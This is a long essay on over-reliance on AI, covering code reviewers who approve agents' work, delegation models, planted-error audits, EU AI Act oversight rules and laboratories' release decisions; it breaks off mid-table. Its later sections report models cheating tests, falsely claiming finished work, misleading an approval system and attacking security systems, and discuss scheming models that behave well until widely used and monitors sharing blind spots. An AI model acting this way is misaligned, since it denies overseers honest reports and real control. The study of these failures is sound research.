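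This makes it harder to tell how far people rely on an AI by watching what they do. Suppose two engineers at the bank approve the same change. One runs no tests, and the other runs ten, none of which involves a refund. If the agent has mishandled refunds, both approve the faulty code, so the second engineer relies on the agent for refunds as much as the first. A test reduces her reliance on the agent for a particular fault only if the fault would change the test's result and she would notice. Ferrario proposes measuring trust by how little people monitor a system. On that measure, the second engineer is less trusting. She may well be, but her tests give the bank no more protection against this fault.

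She would also sincerely deny that she had relied on the agent. On Alonso's theory, we could say she relied on her tests, because she planned the release on the premise that they would have exposed any serious fault. If she had asked the agent to write the tests, she would also have relied on the agent for that premise.

A mistake about her tests could also explain her confidence. Suppose her credence that the code is correct is 0.8 before testing, and she assumes her tests would catch nine faults in ten. When they all pass, on that assumption she should raise her credence to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.98. If the tests could not have caught the faults this agent makes, her credence should have stayed at 0.8. So she may know exactly how often the agent is right and still be much too confident in the code she approves.

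Counting the reviewer's tests would not reveal the mistake. In the study, participants went beyond the compulsory checks in about 91% of cases both before and after they saw their results. But afterward their checks produced evidence of the defect in 57% of cases, up from 42%, and they interpreted that evidence correctly more often.

Participants may behave differently in a laboratory than at work. One described the tasks as low-stakes and said they would check more if the task were serious. Skill also mattered, with the seven advanced programmers fixing 57% of the silent defects and the six beginners fixing 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

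### Doing the work, delegating it or checking it

Checking takes effort, so a person may have good reason to do little of it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI and accept the result, or delegate it and check. The more effort she puts into checking, the more of the AI's errors she finds, with diminishing returns. When she finds an error, she redoes the task herself. She chooses whatever gives her the highest expected payoff.

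In their main numerical example, a worker gains 8 if the task succeeds and loses 6 if it fails. She succeeds with probability 0.75 and the AI with probability 0.65. Using the AI subtracts nothing from her payoff. For a worker named Nadia, the effort of doing the task subtracts 1.75, so her expected payoff from doing it herself is 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 1.75 = 2.75. Her expected payoff from delegating it without checking is 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, so she delegates even though the AI is more likely to fail than she is.

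Whether she also checks depends on how good she is at finding errors. Suppose that checking as hard as she can takes effort she values at 1 and finds one in six of the AI's errors. Each error she finds is worth 8.75 to her, after allowing for the effort of redoing the task and the chance that she fails too. The AI errs 35% of the time, so full checking gains her 0.35 × 8.75 ÷ 6, or about 0.51, which is less than the value of her effort. In this model, checking less hard isn't worthwhile either, so she accepts everything.

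Suppose Nadia believes that the AI is right with probability 0.6, when the true figure is still 0.65. She expects only 8 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 from delegating, so she does every task herself. Her error of five percentage points has moved her from complete reliance to none. She switches at a believed accuracy of 0.625, so a change in her belief from 0.62 to 0.63 would be enough to make her delegate every task.

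The change is abrupt because, for any given amount of checking, Nadia's expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates. If delegating is even slightly better than doing the work herself, delegating everything is best. Huang and colleagues also add a penalty that grows with the square of the share delegated, so that delegating only some tasks can be best. With the penalty they use, Nadia would still go from delegating nothing to delegating everything as her estimate of the agent's accuracy rose from 0.625 to about 0.64.

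Nadia's mistake benefits her employer. In the illustration, the employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears three tenths of the cost of her effort. It gets about 7.0 when she does the task and 4.9 when she delegates without checking. Correcting her belief from 0.6 to 0.65 would make her better calibrated, but she would then delegate without checking, and her employer would lose about 2.1 per task. Ruth's case showed that calibration training does not help when an overseer's payoffs differ from her employer's, and Nadia's shows that it can do harm.

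The results differ for a better checker, who could find half of the AI's errors with full effort. She delegates and checks at either belief, 0.6 or 0.65, and checks only a little harder at the lower one. At the true figure, about 76% of her tasks succeed, slightly more than if she did them all herself. An employer who wants to avoid sudden changes in reliance might therefore do more good by making people better at checking than by correcting their beliefs about the AI.

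Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the jumps visible, not as estimates. They also use one clinician's readings of chest X-rays to show how the quantities could be estimated from real data. The clinician alone got 17 of 38 cases entirely right, and the AI alone got 14. With the AI, the clinician got 15 right in about two thirds of the time the clinician took alone. That fits accepting more errors to save effort, but a difference of two cases is far too small to establish it.

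We also shouldn't expect a whole workforce to start relying on the AI at once. People differ in how burdensome they find the work, so their thresholds differ, and average reliance would rise gradually with belief in the AI, as Biswas and colleagues found.

A more serious limitation is that the workers in the model know how good they are at checking, while the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* apparently did not. If Nadia wrongly believed that full effort would find half of the AI's errors, she would delegate and check fairly hard. She would look diligent, but only 68% of her tasks would succeed, compared with 75% if she did them herself. Huang and colleagues suggest that employers could reward checking where they can observe it. That would help if the checking they observed found errors, but people could also earn the reward by rerunning the supplied example.

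### A company that doubled its output

Huang and colleagues also consider workers who have too little time to do the task themselves and so may delegate it to an AI they would otherwise have avoided. Something similar can happen to reviewers when AI increases the amount of work they must approve.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main code. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the monthly number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

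The number of pull requests more than tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers commented on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved twice as many as before without comment.

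The usual measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

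The company let about a third of changes through without human review, up from about a ninth, so it clearly came to rely more on AI, whatever anyone there believed. It is much harder to say how far individual reviewers relied on AI, because an approval without comments may mean that the reviewer read every line and had nothing to add, or that she didn't open the file. He et al. had no record of what reviewers believed about the code.

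The data also can't show whether the company relied on AI too much. Less human review was sensible if the agents and the AI reviewers were good enough. Otherwise, reversal rates may have stayed flat because fewer people were looking for faults. For example, a function that merges back-to-back classes could run for months before anyone complained, and most of the participants who missed that defect would have recorded a confident approval.

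The number of comments is also an ambiguous sign of scrutiny. At this company, AI-authored changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. In open-source projects, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four out of five agents drew more comments on average than pull requests from people. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also found fewer human review comments per line of code in leading open-source AI projects. These results are compatible because a large change can attract more comments than a small one and still get less attention per line.

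*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record what kind of human review each AI output received and the severity of any defects found. These records would connect approvals to outcomes more closely than reversal rates do, but they would still omit defects that nobody noticed.

### Planting known errors

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, points out that a record containing only accept or reject decisions gives no evidence that the reviewer could tell good work from bad, and that an approval given after careful review looks the same as one given without checking. The same problem applies to reviews of safety research produced by an AI.

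One remedy is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests planting flaws, such as a code change with a backdoor, across all the work of a company's AI agents and measuring the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. According to the same paper, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and nobody has published a comparable test of the people who do that review.

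A test of this kind also needs sound work as well as faulty work, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested automated checks on 65 planted defects and 69 sound changes. The checks stopped 64 of the defects, but the AI models that detected the most defects also wrongly rejected the most sound changes. Researchers could calculate a reliance loss and a discrimination loss for reviewers at work if they had both kinds of case and a record of what each reviewer would do without advice.

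Reviewers should also have to say what is wrong. Otherwise, a lucky rejection will count as catching a defect. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) planted eight defects in an AI's plan and data analysis for 20 participants, and counted a catch only if the participant identified the defect in their own words.

The choice of errors largely determines the result. Dissanayake and colleagues would have reported that people catch 75% of silent defects if they had planted only the refund defect, and 8% if they had planted only the timetable defect. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. For each of the seven they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak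 notes that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers.

Planted errors may also make people review better, if they find out what they missed. The rise from 28% to 51% after participants in *Looks Fine to Me* saw their results is encouraging, but every participant saw them, so practice could explain part of the gain. The effect of an obvious failure may not last. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. This is weak evidence, because the second group had only six people, but it suggests a company might have to plant errors often to keep reviewers alert.

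A catch rate doesn't show why reviewers miss errors. One engineer might read half of all changes and find 80% of the errors in them, while another reads every change and finds 40% of the errors. Both catch 40% overall, but the first needs more time or a reason to read, and the second needs training. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes a test that could help distinguish these cases. The people responsible for a piece of work explain it to independent auditors without AI help, and if they can't, development of that work stops until they can. An engineer who had never read the code would probably fail, but one who passed might still have missed an error in it.

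Rare misses are also hard to measure. If an engineer catches all 20 planted errors, her true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that she misses no more than 1% of errors, she would have to catch about 300 in a row.

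## The European Union's rule on over-reliance

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, and it explicitly mentions over-reliance. A software company, by contrast, can largely decide for itself how much human review its code gets.

A system is high-risk if it is one of the regulated products covered by the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of one. It is also normally high-risk if its purpose is listed in Annex III, in fields such as education, asylum and credit scoring. The bank's AI code reviewer would probably not be high-risk, but a system that scores loan applicants normally would be. Suppose the bank buys such a system, and a loan officer, Petra, sees its recommendation before she decides each application. Under the Act, the firm that developed the system is the *provider* and the bank is the *deployer*.

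### The duties and when they begin

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the official text with amendments up to 27 July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both.

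Under paragraph 4, the provider must enable Petra to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse any recommendation and to stop the system safely. Paragraph 4(b) also requires the provider to enable her to "remain aware" that she may rely on the output automatically or too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias. These duties apply only as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

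The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the bank's own duties. The bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, although a bank can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that financial law already imposes. Article 26 does not mention over-reliance, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Neither article limits how many applications Petra has to decide in an hour.

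These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with purposes listed in Annex III, such as Petra's, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

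The duties apply to a system put on the market before the relevant date only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if unchanged. The bank could therefore keep using an unchanged loan system without these duties ever applying.

### Does awareness change what people do?

Paragraph 4(b) is meant to prevent a pattern of action, but it requires a state of mind. Petra could know all about automation bias and still accept every recommendation late on a Friday, or she could check every file carefully without ever having heard of it. It is unusual for a law to require a state of mind. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) analyses New York's rules for lawyers who use AI and says they don't mention trust because "law regulates conduct, not attitudes".

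Other European rules are closer to that principle. Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. It forbids the deployer from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice asked whether the final loan decision was decisively based on an automated score. If it was, the decision could count as automated even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. Petra's refusals could therefore legally count as automated decisions, no matter how aware she was of automation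 bias.

Of the studies discussed so far, Skitka's second flight-simulator experiment comes closest to testing whether awareness reduces over-reliance. Explaining automation bias to participants helped more reliably than ordering them to verify. This gives some support to paragraph 4(b), but participants who received the explanation still followed 43% of the wrong directives. They were also tested soon after training, whereas Petra has to "remain aware" for as long as she does the job.

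Following fewer wrong directives is an improvement only if people still follow the right ones. Li and colleagues' warning that an AI was overconfident also led people to reject more of its right suggestions. That warning was about the AI's flaw, not the participants' own tendency to over-rely, but a warning about that tendency might well have a similar effect. If Petra learns that she accepts too many recommendations, she has a reason to reject more of them, but she hasn't learned which ones to reject.

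Laux and Ruschemeier raise the same concern about the law. A provider trying to show compliance might design its system to cast doubt on its own output, so that overseers correct it too often. The bank and its applicants would be harmed when Petra rejected good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted this, preferring some human error to letting machines take over decisions.

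The duty may also achieve less than the evidence suggests it could. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to notify, which they could meet with a paragraph in the manual. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The Omnibus has weakened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but need not guarantee a particular level of it.

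### Why one decision proves little

Courts often have to establish states of mind, such as intent in criminal cases, so awareness can in principle be proved. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that if providers must make overseers effectively aware of automation bias, its occurrence could serve as evidence that the provider failed to do so.

That inference depends on how closely awareness and conduct are linked. An overseer who understands automation bias perfectly may still accept bad recommendations because she has to decide on forty in an hour. The provider would then be held responsible for the bank's staffing. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the deployer, here the bank, controls many of its causes, including workload and training. They think the bank's duty to provide competent and well-supported overseers should also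 cover awareness, as far as the bank controls those causes.

Proving that bias occurred is harder still, because a legal case usually concerns one decision or a few. Suppose nine in ten loan officers are attentive and catch 80% of the system's mistakes, while the rest are inattentive and catch 20%. If all we know is that an officer let one mistake through, the probability that she is inattentive is 0.1 × 0.8 ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.31, so she is still more likely to be attentive. If she had let through 15 of 20 mistakes, she would almost certainly be inattentive.

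Re-enacting the oversight process as an experiment would supply more cases, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive for most disputes. They think courts will depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers had been told or look for decisions made suspiciously fast. The logs that Article 26 requires would help with that.

There may also be no agreed right answer. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a provider states that its recruitment system is fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. This is unfair by the provider's measure, but the employer's overseer may judge that the process was fair, and European courts have relied more on context than on statistics in deciding what counts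 as discrimination. If the overseer lets the result stand, it is unclear whether she has over-relied on the system or exercised her own judgement, as she was appointed to do.

### Measuring over-reliance across many cases

Automation bias is hard to prove in a single decision, which is a reason to test many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier say the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for this bias, though they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost. Williams, writing about American lawyers rather than the AI Act, describes the evidence such tests would need to produce.

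The New York rules and guidance require lawyers to do three things, and Williams matches these with ideas from research on automation. A lawyer must know a tool's limits, so her confidence in it should match what it can do. She must check its output as much as the tool and the task warrant, which requires knowing where the tool is strong and weak. She must then decide whether to rely on each output, accepting the right ones and overriding the wrong ones.

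The first two duties depend on evidence that a lawyer has before she decides. If she has often used a tool to summarise short documents and now asks it to draft arguments from a large set of long ones, her experience is a poor guide to how much checking the drafts need. A national ethics opinion from 2024 allows less checking where earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis" for relying on the results, but Williams finds no body of evidence from which the lawyer could learn how often this tool fails at this task.

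Williams proposes measuring the third by two rates, the share of correct output people accept and the share of incorrect output they catch. Unlike the scores for relative AI reliance and self-reliance, these rates don't require the overseer to give an answer before seeing the AI's, so a bank could collect them during ordinary work if it planted known errors.

Suppose Petra's department receives 1,000 recommendations, and 50 of them are wrong. The table shows invented results before and after the provider adds a warning about automation bias.

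| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 931 of 950 (98%) | 855 of 950 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 15 of 50 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Right decisions overall | 94.6% | 88.0% |

With the warning, officers catch 10 more mistakes but also reject 76 more sound recommendations, so the warning is worthwhile only if missing a mistake is more than 7.6 times as harmful as rejecting a sound recommendation. An inspector who looked only at the catch rate would overlook the extra rejections and call the warning a success. Under Article 14, oversight should suit the risks, but the article doesn't specify how to weigh one kind of error against the other.

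A low catch rate also doesn't prove automation bias, because people can make the same mistakes as the system without being influenced by it. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, even raters who never saw the AI assistant's work made many of the same mistakes. The bank would therefore need a comparison group of officers who decide the same applications without seeing a recommendation.

Further comparisons could help divide responsibility between the bank and the provider. If Petra's catch rate rises when the bank halves her workload, the bank's staffing is part of the problem. If it rises when the provider changes how the screen displays recommendations, the provider's design is also part of the problem. Neither comparison would show whether she is aware of automation bias, but the rule is meant to reduce harm, and for that the catch rates matter more than her awareness.

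This kind of test misses some errors. Williams distinguishes errors in a document, such as an invented citation, from omissions, such as a binding precedent that the tool missed. Nothing on the page reveals an omission, so a reviewer can find it only by redoing the work. If the loan system leaves a relevant payment out of its summary, Petra could read the summary carefully and still be misled. Researchers can plant omissions too, but if officers caught few of them, that would be a reason to give them the original files rather than tell them to pay more attention.

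Williams also writes that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document, because it is a particular piece of writing and not a sample. This seems too strong and hard to reconcile with the proposal to report failure rates by task. A failure rate can show how often a tool and its reviewers let errors through, even though it can't establish whether a particular filing is correct. The rate goes out of date when developers change their models, which they sometimes do without changing the name.

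Williams argues that without such evidence, institutions resort to procedure. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. The court ordered the lawyer to take courses on AI. A provider could similarly comply with paragraph 4(b) by issuing a warning and recording that every overseer had read it.

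### Standards and guidance so far

The details will depend largely on technical standards. The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on human oversight and other subjects. Such standards can give a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a provider who follows them has met the corresponding legal requirement. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on the opposite of over-reliance, the tendency to distrust algorithms that are more accurate than people.

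The German standards institute, DIN, published a draft of the human oversight standard on 7 August 2026 as part 3 of its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with public comments open until 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's summary, also titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so it could give the bank little guidance on workload.

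The Commission has also begun to issue guidance, starting with which systems count as high-risk. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, under the draft guidelines of May 2026, involving a person does not stop a system from being high-risk. But the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as those not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Providers judge whether their own systems qualify. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make a person defer even to a system meant only to support her, and that paragraph 4(b) does not protect anyone once a system is exempt.

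Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) reports that further guidelines will cover the obligations themselves. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's guidelines are to cover Articles 14 and 26, so they could clarify whether a warning is enough or providers and deployers must measure which AI outputs overseers accept and which errors they catch.

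## Decisions to release a model

A loan officer such as Petra decides one application at a time, but a laboratory that releases an AI model makes a single decision that affects all the model's users and sometimes other people. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy to guide this decision. Both policies name dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards for models that have them. The laboratories have to apply these policies while still testing a model, so they sometimes act before they know how dangerous it is.

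### Treating a model as dangerous without claiming that it is

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than its earlier models had. Its policy required ASL-3 for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that "we have not determined whether the ASL-3 Standard is required for this model". It could not rule out the need for the new protections, and it might return to the old ones if further tests showed that those were enough.

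OpenAI has taken similar precautions. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on the web, as having High capability in biology, without claiming to have definite evidence that it did. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High in cybersecurity. In August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a forthcoming model, Astra. A model reaches Critical, the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

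By September, after more tests, OpenAI had changed its wording to "we now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold" (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

Until then, the laboratories had acted on propositions they did not claim to have established. They resembled Bratman's builder, who budgets for the highest likely cost although it isn't his best guess. On that reading, the laboratories accepted that their models were dangerous, as a premise for planning, without believing it. A decision theorist would say instead that they had some credence in the danger and a great deal at stake. Suppose protecting a harmless model loses 1, mostly in refused requests and extra computing, while protecting a dangerous one avoids a loss of 50. Protection is then worthwhile at any credence above 1/(1 + 50), or about 2%.

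The phrase "cannot rule out" doesn't help us choose between these readings, because a company could use it with a credence of 5% or 90%. The companies' next actions are more informative. OpenAI isolated the environments in which it tested Astra, restricted the model's network access, paused internal work that did not meet the stricter security requirements, and monitored every use of the model as an agent. Its staff could plan all this from one premise, without weighing the probability again for each server. Anthropic, like the builder, used its premise only for some purposes. It chose protections as if Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but told the public that it didn't know whether the model had. Anthropic also applied the premise to protections only within limits, since its real-time filters at first covered only biological weapons.

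Credence and stakes therefore explain well why the companies adopted these premises, and acceptance better describes how their staff then worked. Neither shows what anyone believed. When Anthropic writes that it has not "determined" something, it is reporting on a formal process. Individual employees may have been almost certain, either way, about whether the model had crossed the threshold. These documents are good evidence that a company can rely on a proposition without asserting it, but much weaker evidence that anyone relied on it without believing it.

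Anthropic had decided to strengthen the safeguards on its next model before it knew whether they were necessary, partly to be ready in time and partly to start learning how to improve them. The second reason would apply even to a model that Anthropic knew to be harmless. So the safeguards alone don't show that the company was relying on the claim that the model was dangerous.

It can also matter whether a company asserts such a claim. In an online discussion, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter asked how a model reaching ASL-3 differs from its being treated as if it had, and whether this difference meant Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. If a promise takes effect only when a company determines that a model is dangerous, the company could adopt the safeguards but put off the determination. Such promises would be safer if they also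 took effect when the company can't rule out the danger.

### The premise behind Astra's release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after saying it believed the model was at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. So OpenAI had moved closer to release while becoming more confident that the model had dangerous capabilities. This was consistent because the release depended on a different premise, that Astra's "safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

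Overestimating Astra's safeguards would be much worse than overestimating its capabilities. If Astra had been less capable than OpenAI feared, the company would have wasted some time and money protecting it. If the safeguards are inadequate, criminals could use Astra to break into important systems, or the model could do so without being told to. A laboratory can therefore sensibly assume from weak evidence that a model is dangerous, but it needs strong evidence to assume that the safeguards will work.

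OpenAI did give evidence for the safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that made no attempt in 100 tests could still have a true rate of about 3%, and it might behave differently outside the test. OpenAI also limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group at first. That reduces the harm a mistake could do, so the company can reasonably release the model with less confidence in its safeguards.

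OpenAI had a recent reason not to depend too heavily on pre-release tests. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures its existing evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

### How AI-produced evidence could mislead a laboratory

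Laboratories may soon leave much of this safety research to AI. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this could lead a laboratory to release a dangerous model even if none of the AIs doing the research was trying to sabotage it.

Under one plan, each generation of AI agents helps to make the next generation safe. This work produces an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess its successor.

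Much of the work behind such an assessment has no clear criteria for success. Experts may reasonably disagree about what an honesty test on a small model implies for a larger one, whereas anyone can check whether a program runs. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about tasks of this kind on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't put a possibly dangerous AI where it could do serious harm and watch what it does, so they have to measure something else and judge how relevant it is. They also have to combine many uncertain results into one probability.

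If people misjudge research done by an AI, they will give the AI flawed feedback in training and then overlook the errors that result. Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's errors to be harder to find. Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that those judges miss. Some will also be unlike human errors. For instance, an AI might put "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI agents can also produce more research than people have time to review. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, also lists limited attention and expertise among the bottlenecks in human supervision.

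A laboratory could be badly misled even if each piece of research were sound. Suppose ten papers each provide some evidence that the next agent isn't scheming. Together they make scheming look very unlikely if they are independent, but if they all assume the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, they may all be wrong for the same reason. A laboratory that overlooked this would be far too confident in the combined evidence and might release a scheming model. In most sciences, later work tends to correct such mistakes, but here the release could do catastrophic harm before anyone noticed the mistake.

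Bowkis and colleagues don't estimate how likely this is, and they grant that many of the errors current models make are relatively easy to catch. When given impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. Their claim that AI safety research lacks safe feedback also seems too strong for a laboratory that gives people access in stages. OpenAI's staff found the failures of its long-running model during limited internal use, in time to pause access. But staged access only helps if the failures are visible, and a scheming model would have a reason to behave well until more people were using it.

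Bowkis and colleagues want the overall assessment to be calibrated and to show low risk. But a laboratory would need hundreds of deployments to check an estimated risk of 1% against actual outcomes. They also suggest testing AI agents on completed research projects whose results the agents haven't seen, which is more practical. These projects have known answers, but success on them might not carry over to judging a new and more capable model.

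### Anthropic's automated researchers

In an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to automate a part of safety research that is easier to check. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train models out of ten known faults, such as deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. Public benchmarks for these faults already existed, so nobody had to rely on personal judgement to decide whether a fix had worked.

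Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. A lack of improvement on a single benchmark made the whole score zero. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to test whether the improvements carried over.

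For all ten faults, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, they compared the agents with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

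Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing how well those ideas performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at leading laboratories might also have done better with more time and resources.

Chen and colleagues don't refute Bowkis and colleagues, nor do they claim to. They warn that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that benchmarks are only proxies for how a model behaves in use. They also say they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. Someone still has to decide whether these ten faults are the important ones and whether the benchmarks measure them well. A laboratory therefore takes much less risk in relying on such agents to find a training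 method than in relying on them to say that the trained model is safe.

One early experiment came closer to a release decision. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten faults, and the version Anthropic released after its full safety training scored 72%. The 65% score is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. However, Claude Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the score on this same kind of audit, so the result is weak evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

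Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of the main study's 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but eight had tried to mislead the system that approved their plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. But the agents, the system that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If that model tends to overlook some kind of cheating, the reviewer may have missed it in the agents' work, and the true rate could be higher.

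A similar doubt applies to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models had made the ratings, so anyone who uses the index to argue about how fast to automate research is relying on Claude's judgement of its own role. The figure may well be accurate, and people could test it by rating a random sample of the work themselves.

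### Five checks with a shared blind spot

Suppose a laboratory uses five AI checks, and each misses a given flaw 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it with probability 0.1⁵, or once in 100,000 cases.

Now suppose the five checks share a blind spot, so that they all miss the same 5% of flaws. For each check's overall miss rate to stay at 10%, it must miss about 5.3% of the other flaws, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is about 0.10. About one flaw in 20 now gets past all five checks, which is 5,000 times as many as before, although each check still misses 10% of flaws.

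This can change whether the laboratory should release a model. Suppose the laboratory's credence that the model has a serious flaw is 0.2 before testing, and the checks never raise false alarms. The table shows what the laboratory's credence that the model is safe should be after testing.

| Result | Credence that the model has no serious flaw |
|---|---|
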